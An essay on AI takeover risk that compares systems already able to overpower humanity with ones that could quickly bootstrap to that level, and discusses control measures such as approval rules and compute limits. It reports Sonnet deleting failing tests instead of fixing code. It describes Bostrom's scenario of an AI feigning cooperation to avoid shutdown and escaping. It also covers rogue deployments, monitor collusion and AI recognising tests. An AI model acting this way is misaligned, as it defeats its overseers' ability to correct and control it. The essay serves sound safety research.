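# Takeover Risk from AI That Could Rapidly Become Overwhelmingly Capable

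## Overwhelming capability and the ability to reach it quickly

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future against human wishes. Researchers have debated the possibility for decades, and lawmakers have recently taken it up. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), writing for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, point to California's Senate Bill 53, a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. All three include duties for developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control of their systems.

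Some AI systems might be able to overpower humanity without becoming more capable. Others could not, but might be able to build or become such a system within months. Researchers disagree about how much this difference should matter when judging whether an AI is capable enough to pose a takeover risk.

A takeover differs from a serious accident because it is irreversible. If an AI locked a company's staff out of their own servers for a week, they would lose control only temporarily. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the permanent version as disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading and any realistic means of regaining it. People might stay alive and even prosper. Under this definition, handing work to machines is not disempowerment as long as people keep real decision rights and can replace the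 systems they rely on. The term is somewhat wider than takeover, since it also covers a slow build-up of dependence in which no AI seeks power.

An AI is misaligned when its aims conflict with what its developers or users intend. It need not be hostile or conscious. Control over money, computers or institutions helps with many goals, so a system that can plan may have reason to seek control whatever its goal is. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures* that the most straightforward way of training very powerful AI, in which one neural network masters many different tasks with the help of human feedback, would probably end in takeover unless developers took specific steps to prevent it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more guarded. He thinks an AI with a general incentive to seek power must also judge the attempt worthwhile overall,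 given its chance of success, what it would have to do along the way, and how well it would fare if it carried on as normal.

The next two definitions concern only an AI's capability, which is separate from its aims. An AI with excellent aims may never try to take over even if it could, and a misaligned one may be too weak to do much harm.

### The two kinds of system

An overwhelmingly capable system could take over with the abilities it already has, even if people knew of the danger and resisted. A system that would first have to become much better at hacking or weapons design, say, does not qualify. Neither does one whose success depends on surprise. A system that governments could defeat by switching off a few data centres once they understood what was happening might be very dangerous without being overwhelmingly capable.

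A bootstrap-capable system could not yet take over, but it could quickly build or become a system that could. The time it would need to do this is its bootstrapping time. "Quickly" has no sharp limit, but four months clearly qualifies and thirty years clearly does not, because people would have decades to notice and respond.

Sienicki and Sienicki offer a notation that helps here. They write C_AI(t) for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, constrain and interrupt what AI does. The gap between them is

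G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t).

The gap G between AI capability and control is already too wide for resistance to help when a system is overwhelmingly capable. It may look comfortable today for a bootstrap-capable system, where the worry is its rate of change, dG/dt, which is positive whenever AI capability grows faster than control. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that nobody has a common scale for measuring capability and control, and that a widening gap does not by itself show that control is inadequate, since existing safeguards may have spare margin.

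An approved capability level is the highest capability that those responsible for a system have examined and agreed to allow. Anyone who sets one needs to consider how quickly the system's capability can change. If they examine a bootstrap-capable system in March and find it acceptable, by June it may be acting with capabilities that nobody has examined.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps make better AI, which then makes further improvements, is the process that could move a system from one class to the other. The British statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. He thought that whether this led to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines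 handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

Six years later, Good (1965) gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. The term "intelligence explosion" now means a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by recursive self-improvement. Yet Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

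If a machine can design a better machine, it follows that some improvement will occur, but not how much. An article on Gizmodo is therefore too generous in calling the passage "a simple and elegant proof". Suppose that a system's first redesign raises its ability by 10 per cent, and that each later redesign yields half the percentage gain of the one before. Ability then levels off about 21 per cent above where it started. With a steady 10 per cent per round, ability doubles in a little over seven rounds and keeps growing. Even then, the result is an explosion only if the rounds are short, since seven rounds take seven weeks if each lasts a week, but 14 years if each lasts two years. Good's argument therefore needs further premises about the returns to each round and its length. Eliezer Yudkowsky recast the argument as a question about growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment" and treated the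 subject as an open problem.

The word "self" in "self-improvement" often confuses people because it suggests a single program editing its own code. Good wrote about machines that design other machines, so the idea included building a successor from the beginning. A present-day model could do this by writing the training code and preparing the data for a new neural network, without changing its own weights (the numbers a network learns in training).

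A whole research process can also improve itself. Many copies of a model might propose experiments, write the software, run the tests and sort the results, while human researchers do whatever the copies do badly. Each new model then helps produce the next one. Handing this research and engineering to AI is usually called AI R&D automation. It can happen inside one laboratory or across an industry, so Yudkowsky distinguished local intelligence explosions from distributed ones.

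Company safety policies reflect the broad meaning. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's concern that models that accelerate AI progress could result in the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". The harm comes from those other models, and the policy addresses people who misuse the accelerating model, which need not act on its own. A rule that only forbade a program to alter its own code would not block most of these routes.

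### When intervention would come too late

Researchers have struggled to turn "able to take over" into a test that anyone could apply. Commenters on a forum page of Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued over one attempt, the term "takeover-capable AI". Roughly, an AI met the definition if a takeover attempt would have more than a 25 per cent chance of success, assuming no other actors had access to powerful AI. Indirect routes also counted. The AI might escape and build a more powerful AI, under its control, to take over; help its developers seize power; or join forces with an adversary of the United States. The term therefore did not separate AIs that are already overwhelmingly capable from those that could quickly become so, a distinction that is central to this part of the debate.

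A critic objected that the definition might already cover existing systems. If nobody else could ever have powerful AI, any leading AI company or rival state could go on to build something better without competition, and its chance of taking over might well exceed 25 per cent. That figure would mostly reflect the assumption about everyone else rather than the capability of the AI it had now.

The critic proposed comparing outcomes instead. For theft, the critic compared a world in which developers immediately secure their future models with one in which thieves copy the current models first and developers reach the same level of security afterwards. If takeover is significantly less likely without the theft, for example half as likely or less, then stealing the current models would be catastrophic. For power-seeking, the critic compared a world in which developers immediately acquire good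 judgement about which models are too risky to deploy with one in which they acquire it six months later. Both comparisons isolate what today's systems add to the danger. The critic also suggested a simpler repair, counting an AI only if the AI itself had a better than 25 per cent chance of taking over and would end up holding the power.

The commenter defending the term conceded that it was awkward but found the comparisons even harder to reason about. Under the commenter's new definition, an AI is takeover-capable once plausible interventions on known human-controlled institutions within a few months would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. An AI could meet this condition if it could take over autonomously, or if some group could use it to seize power almost at once and then resist any intervention.

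Suppose an AI is running a "rogue deployment" inside OpenAI, meaning that copies of it are using the company's computers without anyone monitoring them. Under the months test, this is not enough to meet the new definition if outsiders could still defeat the attempt by forcing the company to substantially improve its security and controls. The AI depends on an institution that people can find and reach. A government could order the machines turned off, send in auditors and restrict access to the weights, and the company's managers would have to answer to a court if they refused.

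An AI that falls short of the definition may still be dangerous. The definition concerns interventions that people could plausibly make, but a government that doesn't know about the rogue deployment won't make any. An AI could fall short of the definition in January and still take over in June because nobody acted in between. The defender wanted to identify the stage at which even aggressive intervention by many parties might come too late, and danger can begin well before that.

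The critic also asked what plausible intervention would keep China's chance of takeover below 25 per cent if no other country could build powerful AI. China could develop its own supply chains and put its factories and data centres underground, so outsiders might slow it down but would struggle to stop it. The defender replied that delay was enough. This reply preserves the definition but makes it somewhat less precise, because "prevent" now includes "postpone", and nobody in the exchange settled how long a postponement has to last.

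### Global vulnerability

Carlsmith describes two ways developers can keep people safe from an AI. They can shape what it wants, which he calls motivation control, or what it is in a position to do, which he calls option control. Monitoring and computer security are examples of option control. A developer who makes no effort at option control faces a "vulnerability condition" if some AI, or some set of AIs, would then have a way of gaining power against human wishes with a non-trivial chance of success.

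Such a condition is local when the AI's success would do limited damage. For instance, an AI might be able to manipulate its own training to preserve its values but have no way to escape or take over. The condition is global when failures of control would have a non-trivial chance of leading to a full-scale loss of control that people might never recover from.

A single AI with a decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case. Carlsmith takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 defined it as a level of advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger version, in which the AI could take over very easily and by many different routes. Such an AI would hardly need to worry about failure. If it were inhibited against lying, for example, it could probably find a route that required no lies. Even a modest use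 for the world's resources might then be enough for it to attempt a takeover. His earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* points out that the classic analyses of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that an AI would be this powerful. Without that assumption, an AI has to weigh the cost of failure, and the argument that it would attempt a takeover needs much more detail.

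Global vulnerability can arise well short of that extreme, even if a takeover would have a modest chance of success and require several AIs. The AIs might coordinate, as when an AI assigned to monitor another approves actions that it recognises as dangerous. They might also go rogue separately. For example, people could turn to one company's model for help against a rival company's rogue model, and the helper could stop following instructions too.

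Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive strategic advantage if capabilities rose extremely fast. He does not think this is obvious, because somewhat weaker AIs would already be helping to guard it and competing projects might be close behind. He is less hopeful about avoiding global vulnerability, because the guards would also be powerful AIs, and people could not take their cooperation for granted.

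Carlsmith's definition of global vulnerability includes bootstrap-capable systems because it depends on what would happen if nobody applied safeguards. He lists several failures that could give a superintelligent AI a decisive advantage, including the AI escaping from the developer's servers and gaining options to improve its own capabilities, and he already finds it frightening to depend on preventing them. The same reasoning applies to a weaker AI that could take over if it had a few months of free access to computers. Global vulnerability can therefore begin before an AI is capable of takeover by the months test, when outside intervention would still work.

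### Three systems compared

Three hypothetical systems show how these definitions apply. System A would win today against the united resistance of the world's governments. System B would lose today, but if it could use its developer's computers unnoticed for three months, it could train a successor that would win. System C speeds up human researchers but achieves little without them.

| System | Class | Takeover-capable on the months test? | Global vulnerability? |
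|---|---|---|---|
| A | Overwhelmingly capable | Yes | Yes, in the extreme form |
| B | Bootstrap-capable, with a bootstrapping time of three months | Not yet, if outside intervention could still end the project | Yes, if the project would have a real chance of success without safeguards |
| C | Neither | No, unless some group could use it to seize power almost at once | Not from C alone, on the facts given |

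System A counts as overwhelmingly capable only if resistance would fail. Suppose its plan relied on several thousand employees who believed they worked for an ordinary company and would walk out if they learned the truth, or suppose it could run in only two data centres, both of which a government could disconnect. System A would then need secrecy, so it would no longer count as overwhelmingly capable. It might still take over by surprise, without improving itself. Such a system fits neither class neatly, since a bootstrap-capable system by definition cannot take over yet, but it would certainly be a case of global vulnerability.

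If System B had already copied itself to computers in several countries, and could finish its successor there after being discovered, a few months of intervention might no longer be enough. It would then pass the months test without having become more intelligent, and would differ little from System A in practice. But the successor would take years rather than three months if it needed a hundred times the computing power that the developer owns, or chips from a factory that does not exist yet. Improvements might also shrink from round to round, as in the example where ability levels off at 21 per cent, leaving the successor below the level needed for takeover.

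If a developer noticed every unexplained training run within a day, System B would not get its three unnoticed months. It would still be able to exploit such a period, so the danger would return if the monitoring lapsed. In Carlsmith's terms, the developer would be using option control successfully inside a vulnerability condition. Neither monitoring nor good aims would change System B's class, although good aims would remove its motive for a takeover.

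System C would become bootstrap-capable if it could do research without its human colleagues and obtain enough computing power. As described, the work stops when they go home. To continue alone, it would have to choose worthwhile experiments, judge the results and recover from its own mistakes. A large speed-up is poor evidence that it could, because it might let researchers do five years of work in one and still be unable to make progress without them. Those researchers could use it to build System B, or even System A. That would be recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, but people would take part in every round and could examine each new system before building the next.

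## The case for treating the two systems as equally dangerous

System A could take over today, while System B would need three months without being noticed. A developer who discovered in that time that System B was misaligned could still switch it off, which might not be possible with System A. The case for treating the two as equally dangerous is that this advantage may be small. People may not discover the misalignment within three months, and System B may need nothing from them in that time, including money, chips or permission. If so, letting System B run is almost as dangerous as letting System A run.

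How close a bootstrap-capable system comes to being as dangerous as one that is already overwhelmingly capable depends on how likely people are to stop its bootstrapping project before it finishes. Suppose people have a 1 per cent chance each day of discovering the project, and that discovery always ends it. A one-week project then succeeds about 93 per cent of the time, a three-month project about 40 per cent of the time, and a three-year project about once in 60,000 attempts. If the daily chance is only one in 10,000, because hardly anyone is looking, the three-year project succeeds about nine times out of ten. These figures are invented, but any claim that a bootstrap-capable system is "nearly as dangerous" depends on assumptions about how long the system needs and how alert people are.

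### Bostrom's four phases

Nick Bostrom's takeover scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014) is the best-known version of the case. It has four phases, and the system becomes overwhelmingly capable at some point in the second or third.

In the opening phase, which Bostrom calls pre-criticality, researchers build a "seed AI", a term Yudkowsky coined. The LessWrong entry *Seed AI* defines it as a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human intervention. Bostrom's seed AI, however, relies on its programmers at first and does more of the work itself as it improves. Early on it resembles System C, which achieves little without its human colleagues. It becomes bootstrap-capable when it could continue improving itself without its programmers, which may be some time before anyone allows it to.

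The recursive self-improvement phase begins once the AI does most of the work of improving itself. An intelligence explosion follows, and by its end the system is what Bostrom calls "strongly superintelligent". Katja Grace's reading-group guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take control: amplifying its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so an AI with all six would be overwhelmingly capable by almost any definition.

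It would not need all six at the start. Skill in AI research might be enough, because the AI could use it to build the social or strategic skills it lacked. A developer might therefore conclude that a bootstrap-capable system was harmless because it did badly on tests of hacking and persuasion, when the ability that mattered was AI research.

During covert preparation, the AI works out a long-term plan, behaves cooperatively so that its programmers do not shut it down, and escapes their control if it has to. Whether it counts as overwhelmingly capable in this phase depends on whether it needs secrecy. It does not yet count if exposure would still defeat it, however intelligent it is, but if hiding only saves it trouble, it became overwhelmingly capable earlier, during self-improvement. By the last phase, overt implementation, the AI is clearly overwhelmingly capable because it no longer needs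 to hide. It might begin this phase by killing the humans to remove opposition.

The programmers are needed only in pre-criticality. After that, the scenario requires no decision from them, and the AI's good behaviour removes the most obvious reason to make one. In this sense, little human choice separates the two systems. But Bostrom concludes that a superintelligence would probably reshape the Earth's resources to suit its goals on two conditions: the AI has no "intellectual peers", and people have not arranged effective safety measures in advance. The scenario shows what could happen under these conditions, but other arguments are needed to show that they would hold.

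Bostrom also thinks the abilities needed for such a climb are modest. He defines a threshold that an actor passes if it could eventually take over much of the accessible universe while patient, internally coordinated and unopposed. He judges that humanity is already intelligent enough to pass. Unlike the actor in this test, however, System B would have limited time and face opponents.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that greater intelligence would necessarily give an AI power over people. Bostrom points out that a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity brought humans a spectacular gain in physical power. Davis replies that a much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggests that the gap between a supercomputer and us might be like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, rather than the gap between a human and a mouse. If so, an AI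 could finish the self-improvement phase far more intelligent than people and still be unable to overpower them.

### Four routes to greater capability

Bostrom's self-improvement phase covers several ways for an AI to get stronger, and people have more say over some of them than others.

Research into better algorithms may fail, but a successful new training method or network design doesn't require anyone to build anything physical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence, stresses how fast such improvements can come. MIRI's *The Problem* cites the board game Go, in which AI went within a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. One system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player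 in three days. However, those three days cover only a single training run, not the years people spent developing the method.

Copying an AI requires no research, only computers to run the copies. Running it faster is a separate gain. MIRI notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, although we can't infer from this ratio how much faster a whole AI would think. A system that worked 50 times as fast as a human team would finish a year of the team's desk work in about a week, but it would still have to wait a month for an experiment that takes a computing cluster a month to run.

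Increasing an AI's computing power sometimes only requires connecting more GPUs, the processors on which most AI runs. Buying or renting GPUs costs money and leaves records, and beyond a certain scale someone has to build data centres. People can therefore interrupt this route more easily than the others, unless the AI steals the capacity or its owners supply it anyway for commercial reasons.

The routes also reinforce one another. An algorithm that halves the computing power each copy needs doubles the number of copies that can run on the same chips. A limit on chips alone would slow an AI that could do research, but might not stop it from becoming more capable.

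### The argument from a million copies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, use the copying route to answer the common objection that taking over the world requires a civilisation and an AI is only one mind. Their reply appears in *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect that if an AI could take over with a million copies running, at least a million would be running soon after it was built. Humans need decades to raise and train each new adult, but a company that has trained one AI can copy it onto as many computers as it has. They argue that population growth that takes humans hundreds of years can therefore take AI minutes. Computing also tends to move quickly from doing a task at all to doing it on an enormous scale. Speech recognition and real-time 3D graphics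 once required the most expensive machines, but not for many years. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025, shortly after its release, which is already a fifth of the million copies in their example.

The argument is strong for an AI of exactly this kind. Its bootstrapping time could be shorter than any safety review, and the decision that made it overwhelmingly capable might look ordinary, such as a company adding capacity to meet demand. A developer who tested one copy, or a few hundred working together, would learn little about what a million could do.

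The argument has limits, though. Copying takes minutes only while there are free computers to copy onto. After that, it happens at what Yudkowsky and Soares call the speed of industry. They also acknowledge that today's fleets of AIs do not all work in harmony. A million copies answering separate customers under supervision would have to coordinate before they could carry out one plan. And if an AI lacks an ability that a takeover requires, its copies lack it too. They might acquire it through research, but then the bootstrapping time depends on the research rather than the copying.

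A civilisation has factories and power stations as well as people, but Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could rely on human infrastructure until it was self-sufficient, using existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing DNA synthesis laboratories to make its own biotechnology. They put little weight on the comparison with a civilisation, since they doubt that AI instances will be much like individual people. Their best guess is that an AI would not need so many instances.

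### Byrnes and the brain in a box

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how AI might come to work like the human brain, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, one that doesn't rely on recursive self-improvement. In 2025 he defended much of the older "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small team builds an AI that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days or months. Most safety researchers now consider that scenario very unlikely or already refuted.

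He starts by claiming that large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, will never become superintelligent because they lack a fairly simple core of intelligence that the human brain has. His evidence is the cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. Its design has to fit into a small genome, and not much evolution separates us from chimpanzees, yet humans used that same brain to invent farming, science and rockets. He concludes that a powerful learning algorithm exists that nobody has yet worked out how to build.

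Byrnes then argues that whoever finds it will have little left to do before reaching superintelligence. Language models owe most of their ability to imitating human text, which makes them useful early but limits how capable they can become. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go. Any obstacle that could keep it from superintelligence would also have kept it from doing impressive intellectual work, so by the time it did such work, it would be nearly superintelligent. He puts the remaining research at between zero and 30 person-years, whereas *AI 2027* assumes millions. He expects this stage to take two years at most, and he does not rule out that a single training run could reach both impressive work and superintelligence in the same week.

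Bostrom's rough formula is that the rate of improvement equals the effort applied divided by the difficulty of making progress. Researchers who expect a fast rise from language models usually assume that progress gets harder but AI labour increases the effort even faster. Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low enough that ordinary human effort would produce a fast rise. In his view, an AI that could do excellent AI research would only shorten the end of an already short period.

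The need for computing power would offer little protection either. Byrnes guesses that a brain-like AI could reach human level by training on about one gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the computing developers were using to train language models in 2022. If so, tens of thousands of groups could train one, and the world would already have enough chips to run hundreds of millions.

The weaker system need not be bootstrap-capable, because human researchers may do the last of the work themselves. They could then choose at every step whether to continue or slow down. Byrnes doubts this choice would make much difference, because a deliberate slowdown would require one group to be far ahead, to keep the method secret and to be willing to use its lead for testing. He thinks that even then the slowdown would last months rather than years.

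Byrnes answered the objection that somebody would already have found so powerful a method by saying that a simple idea can still take a long time to find. One of his examples was causal inference, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework for it. He also predicted that language models would remain research aids, comparable to a search engine or a programming tool. That prediction now looks doubtful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, though these cannot yet develop their successors alone. Byrnes had said in advance that he was not sure this would matter, because he is concerned with what happens after the new method appears, whoever finds it.

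In a reply to Byrnes, Greenblatt disputes the claim that so little work would remain. He argues that researchers would have a weaker version of the new method before a complete one, and could combine it with language models. They would also try it on very large clusters long before it ran well on a gaming GPU. He therefore expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence with so little computing, somebody would use far more to train a system that automated large parts of AI research. He adds that a simple core doesn't imply quick progress, since today's language models took years to develop even though he thinks a 30-page guide could explain their core.

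The two also interpret the Go record differently. From AlphaGo Zero's results, Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled human level (2 standard deviations above the median player) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 standard deviations above) takes roughly 30 to 300 times more computing power. Near the level of top human experts, he expects AI to gain only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times more, which few developers could obtain quickly.

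Byrnes answers that a delay would need a specific cause, one that lets the new AI do impressive work but keeps it from superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, and he cannot see what that would be. Greenblatt suggests that early versions might need a thousand times more computing than a human brain to match top experts, and that closing this gap would take time. Another commenter pointed out that evolution finds things by small steps, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that were useful individually. A third commenter replied that engineers who copy a steam engine piece by piece may see nothing move until they add the last piece. Nobody has built such a system, so these remain arguments from analogy. But Greenblatt expects the decisive period to last from six months to a few years, perhaps a decade, and the low end is not far from Byrnes's view.

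### If human-level AI lasts for years

MIRI holds that AI with human-level generality is likely to lead quickly to superintelligence, which it defines as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. When MIRI reposted its essay *The Problem* to a forum in August 2025, people who share much of MIRI's alarm objected to this claim.

Greenblatt challenged the essay's claim that AI vastly outstrips any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. He thought this false so far for Go, chess, mathematics, essays, code and even recognising a dog in a picture. A defender of the essay agreed that the claim was hyperbole, and estimated that chess programs took about 40 years to go from roughly human play to far beyond it, Go programs about eight years, and dog recognition about five. The defender suggested saying instead that people usually stop being able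 to compete within a handful of years, and asked whether the core point would still hold.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that the change considerably complicates the argument for takeover. If AIs about as good as people at software engineering, computer security and AI research existed for several years before vastly superhuman ones, AI's importance would be much more obvious to everyone by the time the superhuman systems arrived. Researchers could put the human-level AIs to work on safety and study them to learn when serious misalignment appears and which remedies work. They could also use them to guard against the stronger systems or to do jobs that the stronger systems weren't trusted to do. The human-level AIs might be misaligned too, but Shlegeris thinks people could probably control them.

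One commenter on *The Problem* estimates that a three-year window makes takeover about three times less likely. Another expects at least six months to a year in which AIs are very helpful for safety work. Shlegeris still puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35 per cent, while MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent unless governments act aggressively and soon.

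The objection weakens the case for treating the two systems as equally dangerous. If human-level AIs exist for years without producing anything overwhelmingly capable, then either they are not bootstrap-capable or bootstrapping takes them years. A System B that appeared late in this period would face defenders with capable AIs of their own. Its daily chance of discovery would be higher than against unaided people, so it would be less likely to get through its three months undiscovered.

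Yudkowsky argues that slower progress does not remove the danger. He compares AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Whether the dragon matures in a day or in ten years, lessons learned from the harmless baby have to work the first time on an adult that can burn the city down. Another commenter argued that tests might mislead because an AI may be able to tell a staged opportunity to take over from a real one. Its developers would then be like engineers who can test a satellite only in a mode it will never use in space.

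Shlegeris grants that some risk always remains, but he does not accept that failure is likely. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. He also sees no reason why AIs should start plotting against people at about the point when they become capable of winning. If they start much earlier, researchers can watch weak plotters and test remedies on them. If they start much later, people will for some time have very capable AIs that are not plotting and can help.

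Yudkowsky answers that too much changes at once. In his example, two dozen things differ between the stage when failures are survivable and the stage when they are not. Researchers notice half of these in advance and work out another six through ingenuity, but nobody foresees the last six. If a third of the safety measures then fail, everyone dies. A commenter objected that this treats every measure as indispensable. If six independent measures each have a two-thirds chance of holding, all six hold only about 9 per cent of the time, but at least one holds more than 99 per cent of the time. Several monitors that can each trigger a shutdown are closer to the second case, because only one has to work. But these figures assume that the measures fail independently, and a single unforeseen change, such as the AI learning to recognise monitors, could defeat them all.

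Even if Yudkowsky is right about the dragon, his argument implies only that an overwhelmingly capable system is very dangerous whenever it arrives. It does not make the weaker system equally dangerous, since a city that has ten years before its dragon matures can still decide to get rid of it. The case for treating the two as equally dangerous depends on the weaker system becoming overwhelmingly capable too quickly for people to notice the danger and act. Bostrom's scenario assumes this, while Byrnes's argument and the argument from copying are each meant to establish it for one kind of AI.

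People who expect a longer interval can still treat the two systems as equally dangerous only if they assume the extra time would be wasted. Yudkowsky believes it would be. He pointed out during the exchange that Anthropic's Sonnet model was already deleting tests that its code failed instead of fixing the code, and asked where the worldwide halt was. Shlegeris agreed that AI companies will probably be far more reckless than his own argument assumes. If Yudkowsky is right, three years of warning may help no more than three months would, as in the case where the daily chance of discovery is one in 10,000. Testing his view would require evidence of how companies and governments respond to warnings.

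## The case for holding AI at approved capability levels

Even if Yudkowsky is right that people would waste three years of warning, they could adopt a rule that doesn't depend on warnings. Under an approval rule, a developer may not make a system more capable until those responsible have examined the next level and agreed to it. Nobody then has to decide to stop a system from improving, because it stays at its approved capability level by default.

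The argument for the rule has five premises:

1. People can still stop a bootstrap-capable system, but they may be unable to stop an overwhelmingly capable one.
2. A bootstrap-capable system cannot become or build an overwhelmingly capable one without inputs that people can withhold, such as computing power and training runs.
3. Evidence that a system is safe at one capability level does not establish that a more capable system will be safe.
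4. Somebody can judge the next level well enough for approval to mean something.
5. Waiting for that judgement does less harm than going ahead without it.

If all five are true, no system should pass to a higher level without approval. Premises 4 and 5 are the hardest to defend.

### Stopping a system before it grows

Premise 1 almost follows from the definitions, since a bootstrap-capable system cannot yet take over. The exception is a system that has already copied itself beyond its developer's reach. A developer therefore needs approval both before making a system smarter and before letting it run outside the developer's control.

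The rule also makes the danger easier to detect. The developer of System B only has to notice a training run that nobody approved, which occupies chips and uses electricity. Without the rule, the developer has three months to discover that the system is misaligned, and a model's aims are hard to observe. In the earlier example, people had a 1 per cent chance each day of discovering the project, and a three-month project succeeded about 40 per cent of the time. If the rule raised the daily chance to 5 per cent, the project would succeed about 1 per cent of the time.

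### Inputs that people can withhold

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, the AI researcher and game theorist Conitzer (2026) describes a simple test of how much an AI can already do alone. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so from a single prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried many changes, apparently with some success. The new model was still poor, which did not surprise him given how little computing power the AI had. This supports premise 2 for ordinary users. Conitzer points out that inside an AI company, more capable models work with far more resources and fewer restrictions.

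In March 2026 Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, published an essay on "capability restraint", meaning efforts to slow or steer AI development so that safety work has time to succeed. He also sees computing power as the most promising point of control, because the most advanced AI chips depend on a handful of companies with very expensive equipment, and the data centres that use them are large and need a lot of electricity.

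Algorithms are harder to withhold. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, if the leading developer paused, a rogue developer with a tenth of its computing power would catch up after a little over three halvings, or just over two years. One with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. The estimate's range is wide, from five to 14 months per halving, so the developer with a tenth of the computing power could take anywhere from about 17 months to nearly four years. Algorithms might improve more slowly during a pause because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or much faster if AI did the research.

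So premise 2 is true for a limited time. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years by controlling computing power, especially if it tightened the limits as algorithms improved. He doubts this would work for decades.

### What the limit has to cover

A rule that bans only self-modification would not stop System B from training a successor, running a thousand more copies of itself or moving to faster hardware, because none of these changes the original program that the approver examined.

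An approval therefore has to specify the whole deployment, not just the model. It might allow at most 1,000 copies of one model to run on a named cluster, with no power to start training runs. Anything beyond that, including a successor built by human staff with the model's help, would need a new decision. The approver also has to measure growth in capability from the last system anyone examined. If a developer may make any change that adds less than 5 per cent without a new approval, ten such changes could add nearly 63 per cent.

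Scientists from China and the West proposed a rule of this kind at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024. According to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*, the signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no AI "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers both exact copies and "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

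This wording is stricter than a capability ceiling in some ways. It forbids an AI from making an unapproved copy of itself even if the copy is no more capable than the original. It requires human assistance as well as approval, so an AI that carried out an approved training run entirely by itself would still cross the line. The line also concerns what an AI is able to do, so System B might cross it without attempting anything, unless its developer's safeguards removed that ability.

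The wording is looser in other ways. Researchers who use an AI to build a much stronger one do not cross the line if they take part at every stage. The wording also does not mention added computing power, although another red line forbids an AI from unduly increasing its power and influence. The signatories covered part of the gap by asking governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. They also wanted developers to bear the burden of proving that their systems would not cross the lines.

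The statement has no legal force. The AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the scientists presented it the next day to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic. The dialogues' later London Declaration, as described in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration*, deals mainly with the nearer dangers of cyberattacks and biological misuse, but it still warns of losing control over increasingly autonomous AI.

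### Why one approval does not cover the next level

Premise 3 rests on developers' inability to safely test how an AI would respond to a real chance of takeover. Yudkowsky's dragon illustrates this problem, which Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls "generalization without room for mistakes". A weak system has no real chance of takeover, so it may behave well because it has good aims or only because it has nothing to gain by misbehaving. In the second case, its good behaviour may stop once it becomes stronger.

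More capable models have already shown failures that weaker ones did not. Conitzer says that leading models have shown several new safety failures in the past two years, and he is not sure that anyone had clearly anticipated them. One of his examples is "self-jailbreaking", in which a model given further training on harmless reasoning tasks reasons its way past its safety training. An approval given before that further training would have offered little assurance that the model was safe afterward.

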